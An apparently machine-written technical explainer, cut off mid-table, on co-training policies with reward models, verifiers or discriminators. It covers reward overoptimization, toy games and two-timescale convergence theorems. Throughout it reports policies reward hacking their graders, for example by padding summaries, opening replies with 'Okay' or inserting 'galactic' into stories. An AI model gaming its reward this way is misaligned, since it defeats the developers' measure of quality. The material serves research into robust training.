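# Learning rates and regularization for training a policy and its grader together

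## How a policy and a grader are trained together, and how it goes wrong

A policy is a model that developers train to produce high-scoring outputs, such as summaries, images or the movements of a robot arm. The grader is the learned model that supplies the scores, and it may be called a reward model, verifier, critic or discriminator. Some developers train the grader first and keep it fixed while they train the policy. Others co-train the two, which means they keep training the grader on the policy's current outputs. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a shift in language-model training toward co-training.

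When a policy and its grader are trained together, every change in the policy alters the data the grader learns from, and every change in the grader alters the score the policy is trained to increase. The two can therefore keep changing in response to each other without settling. To prevent this, engineers use methods such as unequal learning rates, penalties on the steepness of the grader's score, lagging copies of a network, graders that stay frozen for a while, and pools of past graders. These methods often stabilize training, but it is much less clear whether the resulting grader is hard to exploit or has merely changed slowly.

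### A summarizer and its reward model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give a clear early example of the loop. Their policy was a language model that wrote short summaries of Reddit posts, and the work ran in three steps that can repeat. The researchers sampled summaries from the current policy and several other sources, and paid labelers to pick the better of each pair. They then fitted a reward model to the choices. For a post x and a summary y, the reward model returns a number r(x, y), and its training minimizes

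−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the summary the labeler preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred summary's score pulls ahead. In the last step a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the summary, and π₀(y | x) is the probability under the model that the policy started from. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from that starting model. Its average over the policy's outputs is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Stiennon and colleagues included it partly to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model had seen in training.

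Labelers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. But the reward model made errors, including a bias toward longer summaries. When labelers edited a summary to improve it and the edit made it shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time and the larger reward model only 62.6%. This bias is modest on a fixed test set, but optimizing against the reward model pushes the policy toward longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier version of the reward model with varying amounts of optimization. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

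### Why a fixed grader fails, and why people retrain it

An output like this, which the grader scores highly although it is bad by the standard the grader stands in for, is an exploit. The statistical reason for exploits is that a reward model learns from one distribution of outputs, and optimization then moves the policy to another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that good predictions on the old distribution do not guarantee good predictions on the new one, where the policy may put most of its weight on outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data.

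Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows. Human labels cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, the gold score followed d(α − βd). For reinforcement learning, it followed d(α − β log d). The constant α describes the early gain, and β (unrelated to the one in the reward formula above) describes the loss from further optimization. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting policy's level at twice that distance.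 The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had smaller β, so policies could be optimized further against them before the gold score began to fall.

Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty changed when training stopped improving, but did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. The penalty acted much like early stopping, which matters for any method that works by restraining the policy. They caution that this finding may depend on their settings, and that their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, so the curves might not hold for stronger models.

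Those experiments used GPT-3 models, but the basic pattern still holds. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and examined how the results depend on M, the number of preference comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, the permitted KL divergence, whichever is smaller. Optimization beyond K ≈ log M therefore adds risk without adding gain. Doubling the number of comparisons raises that limit by only log 2, about 0.7, whether the collection starts at ten thousand pairs or ten million.

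Training a current model against a fixed grader also goes wrong. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to act as a clinical counselor, using a reward model built on psychologists' preferences. The reward score kept rising through 200 training steps, while the score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel run on creative writing, nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

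The natural remedy is to retrain the grader on what the policy now produces, with the exploits labeled as bad. Baldo and colleagues tried one round of this. They added about 15,000 pairs that showed the discovered behaviors as the losing response, retrained the reward model, and trained a new policy against it. The benchmark score rose and then fell as before, and the new policy's exploits were mostly different ones. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ask whether repeated retraining would resolve the exploitation, postpone it, or make it cycle through changing forms. Co-training takes this repetition to its limit by updating the grader every few policy updates, or even after every one.

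### The same loop in images, imitation and text

Training a policy and a grader together is older than reward models for language. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, the policy is a generator that turns random noise into an image, and the grader is a discriminator that learns to tell generated images from real ones. This setting is convenient because labeling is automatic, with every real image counted as good and every generated one as bad. An image is also a grid of continuous numbers, so calculus gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the score, and training can use that slope directly to update the generator.

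Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied the idea to behavior, using an expert's recorded actions as the good examples. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the alternation as running the current policy, taking a gradient step on the discriminator, and then improving the policy by reinforcement learning with the discriminator's output as its cost.

Text again requires reinforcement learning, but for a different reason. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from a finite list, and gradients can't pass through that pick. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore gave their policy, a small "student" model, only a single number per response. The discriminator learned to score responses from a stronger teacher, GPT-5-Chat, above the student's. When they froze a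 discriminator and trained the student against it, the student was exploiting it after about 300 steps, with responses that ran to 1,300 tokens. They saw no such behavior over thousands of steps when they trained the discriminator alongside the student.

The source of the labels matters more than it may seem. GANs, adversarial imitation and the teacher–student method label examples by origin, so whatever the policy wrote counts as the worse example, even when it is excellent. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) concludes that the learned reward therefore depends on which student responses the discriminator trains on. Such a score can change because the policy has changed, even if the standard for a good answer has not. Human labelers and automatic answer checks instead assess the output itself. *Cooper* (2025) uses automatic checks to supply reliably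 correct examples while the policy and reward model train together. However, human judgment is expensive, and automatic checks exist only for some tasks.

### The small game

A linear example with two parameters, θ and ψ, is enough to show the chase. Suppose each output is a number x, and good outputs equal 0. The policy always outputs θ, and the grader gives an output x the score −ψx.

The policy's own score is −ψθ, and the derivative of that with respect to θ is −ψ. Climbing the score therefore means

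dθ/dt = −ψ.

The grader's job is to score the good output above the policy's. The margin between them is 0 − (−ψθ) = ψθ, with derivative θ with respect to ψ, so

dψ/dt = τθ.

The timescale ratio τ is the grader's learning rate divided by the policy's, so the grader learns faster when τ is above 1. The only resting point is θ = ψ = 0.

If τ = 1 and the policy starts at θ = 1 with a flat grader, ψ = 0, the solution is θ = cos t, ψ = sin t. The grader tilts against positive outputs, which pushes the policy toward the good output at 0. The tilt is greatest when the policy gets there, at t = π/2, so the policy passes 0 at full speed and continues to −1, then swings back in the same way. For any τ, the quantity τθ² + ψ² is constant, because its derivative is 2τθ(−ψ) + 2ψ(τθ) = 0. The paths are therefore closed loops, circles at τ = 1 and ellipses otherwise, and one lap takes 2π/√τ. A faster grader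 shortens the lap, but from this starting point the policy still swings between 1 and −1.

Real training moves in steps. With step size η and τ = 1, a simultaneous update replaces θ by θ − ηψ and ψ by ψ + ηθ. Squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel:

(θ − ηψ)² + (ψ + ηθ)² = (1 + η²)(θ² + ψ²).

Each step multiplies the distance from the centre by √(1 + η²), so the loop becomes an outward spiral. At a learning rate of η = 0.1, a lap takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by about 37%. At η = 0.01, a lap takes about 628 steps and increases it by about 3%. Lowering the learning rate slows the divergence, but no positive learning rate stops it.

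The grader is fixed when τ = 0. If ψ is held at 0.5 and the policy starts at θ = 1, the policy reaches the good output at t = 2 and then keeps moving in the same direction forever. This is the simplest form of overoptimization, in which the measured score rises throughout, here at a constant rate, while true quality rises and then falls.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) used a close relative of this game, the Dirac-GAN, to show that plain GAN training need not converge. The Dirac-GAN allows a family of loss functions; the small game uses the simplest one, flips the sign of the score and adds the ratio τ. The paper proves that the Dirac-GAN's continuous paths are circles and that simultaneous steps always move outward. When the players take turns, steps that are not too large neither grow nor shrink the motion, and in the paper's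 experiments the pair went round in stable cycles with no sign of converging. The lap times and percentages above are calculated from the two rules and do not come from the paper.

Mescheder and colleagues explain that nothing near the resting point pushes the grader's slope to zero. If the policy outputs exactly 0, then dψ/dt = 0, so the grader keeps whatever slope it has, and that slope pushes the policy away from 0 again. Penalties on the slope push it toward zero. The example is a hard case because the good outputs fill only a thin slice of the space of possible outputs, here a single point. For distributions that spread over the whole space, Nagarajan and Kolter had already proved that GAN training converges from nearby starting points at small enough learning rates. Mescheder and colleagues doubt that natural images are spread out this way, so the hard case may not be unusual.

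### Oscillation, collapse and settled exploits

Full-size systems have problems similar to the small game's oscillation. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which co-trains a language model with a discriminator that compares its answers with human ones, lists mode cycling and discriminator forgetting as common failures, in which the policy returns to a style that the grader once penalized but no longer does. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), a discriminator trains alongside a policy that plays chords to live input, and the changing reward destabilizes the policy's learning.

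Training collapses when either the policy or the grader gets too far ahead of the other. A grader that easily separates the policy's outputs from good ones may give them all much the same low score, so the scores no longer indicate how to improve. A grader that lags gives a noisy score that the policy can exploit. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports having to guard against both problems, and *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the lag to taking only one grader update per policy step. In experiments by Chi and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 when both it and the discriminator had a warm-up phase. It scored 49.7 without its own warm-up, which left the discriminator an easy task early on, and 49.0 without the discriminator's, slightly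 below the 49.2 of plain imitation. The small game cannot reproduce the uninformative scores of a grader that is too far ahead, because its grader is a straight line, which has the same slope however far away the policy is.

In the remaining failure, training settles and the curves flatten, but the policy's outputs still have a flaw that the grader does not detect. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that co-training may let both models converge on "a newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking". *CoRe* (2026), which co-trains a video generator with its reward model, shows why the usual charts would miss this. The gap between the scores of generated and real videos grew during training under a fixed reward model, but stayed near zero under co-training. A gap near zero could mean either that the generated videos are good or that the reward model discriminates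 poorly. *CoRe* adds a second training term because a generated video may match a real video's score without matching its quality.

### Stable training and robust graders

Stability and robustness are different properties. Training is stable when the parameters and scores settle or stay within narrow bounds instead of swinging or diverging, and the run's curves show whether this happens. A grader is robust when, once frozen, it withstands a fresh policy or attacker that tries to exploit it within a stated budget, such as a number of training steps or a permitted KL divergence. Measuring robustness therefore takes a new experiment after the run. Even stability remains unsolved for large models. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves convergence for one regularized method but leaves stability at scale to further study.

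The stabilizing tools may succeed for either of two reasons. Steady co-training may make the final grader robust, because each new exploit enters its training data and the corrections accumulate. Or the tools may only damp the changes in the policy and grader, keeping the grader close enough to the policy that no exploit works for long. In that case, the final grader, once frozen, would fail about as quickly as any other. The student that trained for thousands of steps without exploiting its discriminator fits both explanations equally well, because that discriminator was updated throughout. Distinguishing them requires freezing the discriminator at the end and training a new student against it.

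The small game gives some reason to take the deflationary reading seriously. Suppose a tool did bring the game to rest at θ = ψ = 0. The policy would be producing the good output, but the grader's score, −ψx, would be zero for every x. An output of 100 would score the same as an output of 0, so a new policy that started at 100 would stay there.

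## What the theorems on two learning speeds guarantee

In the small game, a larger τ shortened the laps but never made the policy converge. Many theorems show, however, that unequal learning rates can make co-training converge. A grader that learns fast enough stays close to its best response, the strongest grader for the current policy. The policy then descends, in effect, one fixed function of its own parameters, and descent on a fixed function does not cycle. The theorems require certain conditions for this to work, and the small game violates one of them.

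### Two clocks

The theory grew out of stochastic approximation, a way of solving equations by taking small steps based on noisy measurements. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analyzed a version with two step sizes. In the notation of the small game it reads

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + aₙ[F(θₙ, ψₙ) + noise],

ψₙ₊₁ = ψₙ + bₙ[G(θₙ, ψₙ) + noise],

where F is the direction that improves the policy's score and G is the direction that improves the grader's own objective. The small game has F = −ψ and G = θ.

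The step sizes must meet three conditions. First, the sums of aₙ and of bₙ must be infinite, so that both models can move as far as they need to. Second, the sums of their squares must be finite, which keeps the accumulated noise finite because the variance of a noisy step grows with the square of its size. Third, aₙ/bₙ must tend to zero, so that the policy becomes ever slower relative to the grader. The choice aₙ = 1/n and bₙ = 1/n^0.6 meets all three. The ratio bₙ/aₙ = n^0.4, which corresponds to τ, then grows from 1 at the first step to about 16 at the thousandth and about 250 at the millionth.

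Now measure each model's time by adding up its step sizes. Near the millionth step, the grader takes about 4,000 steps to advance by one unit of its own time, and over those steps the policy advances by only 0.004. For the grader's purposes the policy is constant, so the grader follows dψ/dt = G(θ, ψ) with θ fixed. If that equation has a single resting point λ(θ) to which every path leads, the grader ends up near it. One unit of the policy's time, meanwhile, contains more than 250 units of the grader's, so the grader has practically converged before the policy moves noticeably. Putting λ(θ) in place of ψ gives the limiting equation

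dθ/dt = F(θ, λ(θ)).

This equation no longer contains the grader's parameter, and if its solution settles, so does the training. Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, restates the scheme as a pair of equations, the fast one being (1/τ) dψ/dt = G(θ, ψ). As τ grows, the left side goes to zero, leaving G(θ, ψ) = 0, the condition that the grader has finished responding.

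Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, applied the scheme to reinforcement learning. The actor is a policy, and the critic is a grader that estimates the long-run cost of each action. The critic is a weighted sum of features and learns faster than the actor. The actor's gradient depends on the cost function only through its projection onto about as many directions as the actor has parameters. The critic's features need only span those directions, so the critic does not have to learn the whole function, which may be enormous. They proved that, with probability 1, the gradient of the average cost comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. This does not guarantee that the actor settles or that it finds the best policy.

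The argument doesn't require the grader (the critic) to learn faster than the policy (the actor). *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor? (2022)* swaps the speeds, which produces a different algorithm, and proves that this algorithm converges. Whichever model learns faster solves the inner problem. If the grader is faster, the policy always trains against the best grader for its current behavior. If the policy is faster, the grader trains against policies that have already exploited it as far as they can.

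### What the proofs assume

The argument depends mostly on λ(θ), the best grader for policy θ. This target must exist for every policy and change gradually as the policy changes, and the grader being trained must converge to it from any starting point. Vidyasagar requires λ to be Lipschitz, meaning that the best grader changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the policy. Konda and Tsitsiklis ensure that their critic has a unique target by requiring its features to be linearly independent, with a margin that holds for every policy.

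The parameters also have to stay bounded. Borkar's analysis assumed this. *A stability criterion for two timescale stochastic approximation schemes* later gave the first sufficient conditions for it, and Vidyasagar derives it from his other assumptions. One of those is the strong assumption that the noiseless system converges exponentially from every starting point. Under that assumption, and with noise that has zero mean and bounded variance, the mean-squared error falls faster than t^(−η) for every η below 1. Earlier work had proved a rate of t^(−2/3). Vidyasagar also covers biased noise and noise whose variance grows. He acknowledges that his method works poorly when the equations have several solutions.

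In reinforcement learning, the noise is rarely independent from one step to the next, because each state depends on the previous one. Karmakar and Bhatnagar (2015), in *Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Controlled Markov noise*, extended the analysis to this kind of noise at both speeds. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves almost-sure convergence for a general class of two-speed schemes with such noise. The difficulty is showing that the fast parameters don't grow without limit, and the proof bounds them by the largest value the slow parameters have reached so far.

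### When a fixed ratio is enough

Engineers usually fix the ratio of learning rates rather than letting it grow without limit. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, note that schedules with a growing ratio tend to perform badly in practice, because the fast player reaches equilibrium too early and progress stalls. They asked whether a fixed ratio is enough. They study a zero-sum game in which the policy takes gradient steps to lower a function f(θ, ψ) and the grader takes gradient steps to raise it. The small game is the case f = θψ.

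The answer depends on which resting points count as solutions. A Nash equilibrium is a point where neither player gains by moving alone. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that this is the wrong target for games like GAN training, where the designer wants a generator that does well after the discriminator has responded to it. They define a local minimax point instead. Roughly, the grader is at a local maximum for the current policy, and no small change in the policy helps once the grader has made its own small adjustment. With one parameter on each side, and subscripts for second derivatives, a resting point qualifies if

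f_ψψ < 0 and f_θθ − f_θψ²/f_ψψ > 0.

The left-hand condition requires the grader's objective to curve downward, so the grader sits on a peak and not on a plateau or in a valley. The other condition requires the policy's loss, measured after the grader has responded, to curve upward.

Jin and colleagues proved that as the ratio goes to infinity, the stable resting points of gradient descent-ascent become exactly these points, except possibly for some where the grader's curvature is zero. They also proved that no single ratio works for every game. Fiez and Ratliff proved that each strict local minimax point has a finite threshold τ* above which it is stable, and that no other non-degenerate resting point stays stable for all large ratios.

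A small example shows where a threshold comes from. It follows from the definitions and is not taken from either paper, although Jin and colleagues plot a close relative, −x² + 5xy − y². Let the policy minimize, and the grader maximize,

f = −θ²/2 + 2θψ − ψ²/2.

The gradients give

dθ/dt = θ − 2ψ, dψ/dt = τ(2θ − ψ),

so the Jacobian, the matrix of coefficients in these two equations, is

[ 1  −2 ]
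[ 2τ  −τ ].

A two-by-two system of this kind converges exactly when the trace of its matrix (the sum of the diagonal) is negative and the determinant is positive. Here the trace is 1 − τ, and the determinant is −τ + 4τ = 3τ, which is always positive. So the pair converges to (0, 0) exactly when τ exceeds 1. At τ = 1 it circles forever, and below 1 it spirals outward.

The reason is the term −θ²/2. With the grader fixed at ψ = 0, the policy can lower f by moving θ away from 0 in either direction, so (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium. But the grader's best response to θ is ψ = 2θ, and substituting it gives f = 3θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0. Moving θ away from 0 therefore raises f, provided the grader responds soon enough.

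Even above the threshold, the steps must be small. In this example, Fiez and Ratliff's formula for the largest workable policy step gives (τ − 1)/(3τ) for ratios τ from just above 1 to about 14. At τ = 2 the limit is 1/6. A policy step of 0.1 shrinks the distance from the centre by about 2% per step in the long run, and a step of 0.2 enlarges it by about 2%. The limit is only 0.03 at τ = 1.1 and rises to 0.27 at τ = 5, but it falls to 0.13 at τ = 20 and 0.02 at τ = 100 because the grader's steps become large enough to overshoot. Raising the ratio too far can therefore make training unstable unless the engineer also lowers the policy's learning rate.

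Too low a ratio can also produce false convergence. One pair of coordinates in an example by Fiez and Ratliff reduces, after scaling, to f = θ² + 2θψ + ψ²/2. The trace is τ − 2 and the determinant is 2τ, so the pair converges to (0, 0) whenever τ is below 2, including when the learning rates are equal. But at θ = 0 the grader is trained to maximize ψ²/2, which is lowest at ψ = 0. Training therefore converges to the worst grader nearby, and flat training curves would not reveal this. Raising τ above 2 makes this point unstable.

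For large models, the theorem shows that a threshold exists but is little help in finding its value. Fiez and Ratliff compute the threshold, τ*, as the largest positive eigenvalue of a matrix whose side is the product of the two parameter counts. With a million parameters in each model, that matrix has a trillion rows, and its entries depend on the equilibrium that training is supposed to find. Convergence is also guaranteed only if training starts near that equilibrium, and the neighborhood that qualifies may be arbitrarily small.

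### Why the small game has no threshold

Replacing −ψ²/2 with −cψ²/2 in the example, where c is a small positive number, weakens the grader's curvature. The trace becomes 1 − cτ, so the threshold rises to 1/c. A curvature of 0.01 requires a ratio above 100. No fixed ratio can therefore work for every game, because any given τ is too small when c is below 1/τ.

The small game has c = 0 and no θ² term either. With f = θψ, the Jacobian is

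[ 0  −1 ]
[ τ   0 ].

Its trace is zero for every τ, so the loops never shrink. The ratio affects stability by multiplying the grader's curvature, which is zero here. The argument from two clocks fails for the same reason. For any positive θ, the grader can improve by raising ψ further, so it has no best response, and λ(θ) does not exist.

In discrete steps, a faster grader speeds up the outward spiral. If the policy's step size is η and the grader's is τη, each simultaneous update multiplies τθ² + ψ² by 1 + τη². At η = 0.1 and τ = 100, the loop widens by 41% per step, compared with 0.5% at equal rates.

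The source of the labels can change this. Suppose human labelers judge quality directly, the true quality of an output x is −x²/2, and the policy's outputs scatter around θ with variance 1. If the grader fits the slope of its score to those labels by least squares, its best response is ψ = θ, and its learning rule becomes dψ/dt = τ(θ − ψ). The trace is then −τ and the determinant τ, so the pair converges for every positive τ. Fitting to the labels brings an excessive slope back to the right value, which provides the curvature that the small game lacks. A grader that learns only to score good outputs above the policy's gets no such correction, but a penalty on its slope can provide one.

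### How long convergence takes

Local theorems start from a point already near a solution. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, obtained guarantees from any starting point, at the price of a restriction on the grader. For every fixed policy, the grader's objective must be concave, meaning that it has no separate peaks, and the grader's parameters must lie in a bounded set. The policy's side may have any smooth shape. Lin and colleagues then study

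Φ(θ) = max over ψ of f(θ, ψ),

the policy's loss against the best grader. They bound the number of gradient evaluations needed to make the slope of Φ smaller than a tolerance ε.

| The grader's objective | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| strongly concave (curvature bounded away from zero) | κ²ε⁻² | κ³ε⁻⁴ |
| concave (curvature may be zero) | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁸ |

These are orders of growth, with constants left out. The condition number κ is the ratio of the steepest curvature in the problem to the grader's weakest. With noisy gradients, halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 16 if the grader's objective is strongly concave, and by 256 if it is only concave, with no minimum curvature guaranteed. These are upper bounds, so training may go faster.

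The required ratio between the two step sizes follows the same pattern. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization (2024)* cites a local analysis that found that a ratio of order κ is necessary and sufficient in the strongly concave case. This matches the worked example, where the threshold 1/c is the policy's curvature divided by the grader's. Without strong concavity, the paper gives the grader's step divided by the policy's as order ε⁴. This appears to be inverted, because the proof relies on the grader tracking a slowly changing policy. If the policy's step is the smaller one, a tolerance of 0.1 requires a grader step on the order of ten thousand times larger.

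Lin and colleagues mention that their conditions cover the small game with ψ confined to the interval from −1 to 1. The loss against the best grader is then Φ(θ) = |θ|. In continuous time, starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0 with τ above 1, the grader soon reaches its limit at ψ = 1 and the policy moves steadily toward 0. The policy overshoots, and the pair enters a permanent cycle in which the policy swings between −1/√τ and 1/√τ. A ratio τ of 100 keeps these swings within 0.1 of the good output, and 10,000 keeps them within 0.01. The pair never comes to rest, but a high enough ratio makes the remaining motion arbitrarily small. The theorem guarantees this kind of approximate success, but for an iterate drawn at random from the whole run, whereas developers normally keep the last or the best one.

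### Cycles that no ratio removes

Concavity excludes graders with several separate peaks, and neural networks have no such restriction. A small change to the small game shows how much depends on it. Let

f = θψ + k(ψ²/2 − ψ⁴/4),

with k a small positive number. The policy still follows dθ/dt = −ψ, and the grader now follows dψ/dt = τ[θ + k(ψ − ψ³)]. The only resting point is (0, 0), where the trace is τk, which is positive for every τ, so the pair spirals away from it. Farther out, the ψ³ term turns the motion back, and the pair settles into a cycle. This is a form of the van der Pol oscillator, a standard model in physics whose cycle draws in every other path. With k = 0.1 and equal learning rates, the policy swings between about −1.15 and 1.15. A higher ratio shrinks the swing, but only toward a floor of about 0.04.

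The floor exists because the grader has two best responses. When the policy outputs exactly 0, the good output, the graders ψ = 1 and ψ = −1 are equally good, but they push the policy away from 0 in opposite directions. A fast grader stays at one local maximum until the policy has drifted far enough for that maximum to disappear, then moves to the other and pushes the policy back. The points (0, 1) and (0, −1) are the global solutions of the game in which the grader responds to the policy, yet training can't settle at either of them. Jin and colleagues proved more generally that a global solution of a minimax problem need not be a stationary point of the gradients.

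Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, showed that such failures extend well beyond gradient descent-ascent. They proved that a broad class of algorithms and common heuristics all follow the same continuous system in the long run. The attractors of that system draw the algorithms in with probability as close to 1 as desired, and some of those attractors contain no stationary point of the problem. They describe the resulting failures as potentially inescapable. Their examples are two-dimensional and almost bilinear, like the small game with a slight perturbation. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, similarly conclude that gradient methods can converge locally to minimax points in the non-degenerate case but often fail in general.

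Fiez and Ratliff's theorem is consistent with this because it describes what happens near a strict local minimax point, and the perturbed game has none. They note that the theorem does not rule out cycles elsewhere.

### Neural graders against the assumptions

The threshold theorem requires nonzero curvature in every direction of the grader's parameters, and a neural grader does not meet this condition. In a network with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs through and sets negative ones to zero, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every score unchanged. Each best response therefore belongs to a continuous family of equally good ones, and the curvature along that family is zero. This may be harmless, since the scores do not change, but the theorem does not apply as stated.

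The optimizer also affects τ. Adaptive methods such as Adam divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. Suppose both models have a learning rate of 0.0001, but the policy's gradients are typically about 0.01 and the grader's about 1. Measured in plain gradient steps, the policy's effective learning rate is then a hundred times the grader's, although the nominal ratio is 1. The effective ratio also differs between parameters and drifts during training, so setting the two learning rates does not set the τ in the theorems.

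Fiez and Ratliff show that under noise a single decaying step-size schedule suffices, with τ as a fixed multiplier. This is closer to practice than two schedules whose ratio keeps growing. They add that the standard decay conditions shrink the steps too quickly for GAN training. With constant steps, the noise never averages out, so theory can guarantee at most that the pair stays near a resting point.

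The theory partly covers changing data. The proofs with Markov noise allow the policy's current behavior to influence the next batch, as it does in co-training, but they still assume that F and G are fixed functions. If the developers change the labeling instructions or add a new kind of prompt halfway through, F and G change, and the proofs no longer cover the run as a whole.

Training on human preferences also differs from the zero-sum setting because the grader minimizes its error in predicting labels rather than the policy's score. This makes the task a bilevel problem, an optimization whose objective contains the solution of another optimization, here the fitted grader λ(θ). The full derivative of the policy's score is the sum of the direct effect of changing the outputs and the indirect effect of changing the grader's training data. In a zero-sum game the indirect part vanishes, because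 the policy and grader share the objective f, whose derivative with respect to the grader's parameters is zero at the grader's best response. With human labels the indirect part generally does not vanish, and ordinary co-training leaves it out. A proof that alternating updates converge therefore shows only that the direct part reaches zero, which may happen at a point that does not solve the bilevel problem.

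### What a convergence guarantee covers

Lin and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of Φ, a function of the policy alone. They defend this choice with the example of training a classifier to resist adversarial noise. The classifier corresponds to the policy and the noise to the grader, and practitioners want to keep only the classifier. Someone who co-trains a policy to obtain a good grader needs a guarantee about the grader, which the theorem does not provide.

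Finding a grader that holds up against every policy means solving the problem in the reverse order, by choosing ψ to maximize the lowest value of f that any policy can reach. Unless a game is convex for one side and concave for the other, the two orders generally have different solutions, and *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* suggests a separate training pass for each. For the reverse order, the argument from two learning speeds would make the policy the fast learner. Reversing the order doesn't help in the small game, because a policy can lower f without limit against any grader with ψ ≠ 0. The grader with the best worst case is therefore the flat one, ψ = 0, which is useless.

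Convergence also guarantees little about the critic's accuracy on outputs that the policy rarely produces. Konda and Tsitsiklis weight their critic's error on each state and action by how often the current policy visits it, so an action that the policy takes once in a million steps gets a millionth of the weight. They assume that the policy gives every action some probability, so in a small finite problem a long run will eventually try them all. A language model also gives nearly every string some probability, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and no run samples more than a tiny fraction of them.

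The grader fitted to quality labels illustrates this gap. It converges at any ratio, and a run that starts at θ = 1 stays close to 0. Suppose its score also has a defect, a bonus of 1,000 for every output above 50. If the policy's outputs never come near 50, the defect doesn't change the data, the gradients or the path of training, and the local theorems still hold. But if that grader is then frozen, the first attacker whose search finds an output above 50 can exploit the defect.

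## Choosing which side learns faster in practice

The convergence theorems mostly favor a grader that learns faster than the policy. GAN training usually works this way, so the generator trains against a discriminator near its best response. In preference-based training of language models, the policy usually learns faster. Human labels take time and money to collect, so developers run many policy updates against one reward model before they retrain it, and the language model approaches a best response to an out-of-date reward model. Published learning rates and update counts fit this contrast only loosely.

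### A slow grader in the small game

Suppose the policy starts at the good output, θ = 0, but the grader starts with a wrong slope, ψ₀. A well-trained language model is in a similar position when its reward model is biased toward long answers. Because τθ² + ψ² stays constant, the policy is farthest from 0 when ψ reaches 0, at a distance of ψ₀/√τ. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.01 makes both this distance and the lap time, 2π/√τ, ten times larger. With ψ₀ = 0.5, the maximum distance grows from 0.5 to 5, and the lap time from 6.3 to 63 units.

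At a policy learning rate of 0.1, the longer lap takes about 628 steps. If the developers stop after 50 steps, the policy has drifted from 0 to about −2.4, nearly the −2.5 it would reach against a frozen grader. The grader's slope has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.44, and the policy's score has risen smoothly from 0 to about 1.05. Neither curve oscillates, so the run looks stable, although every step has made the outputs worse. The policy does not reverse direction until about step 157.

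A faster grader shrinks the policy's excursion, to 0.05 at τ = 100. But a lap then takes only about six policy steps, and steps that coarse widen the loop quickly. How much a slow grader hurts also depends on where the error starts. When the grader began flat, τ made no difference to the policy's excursion.

### Separate learning rates for GANs

In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) compared training the discriminator and generator at separate learning rates with training both at a single shared rate. They tested DCGAN, a convolutional design, and WGAN-GP, whose discriminator has a gradient penalty. To score images, they introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes real and generated images through an image-recognition network, fits a Gaussian to the network's features for each set, and measures the distance between the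 two Gaussians. For text, they measured how far the frequencies of short sequences differed from those in real text. Lower is better on both measures.

| Model and dataset | Grader's rate ÷ policy's | Score, separate rates | Score, shared rate |
|---|---|---|---|
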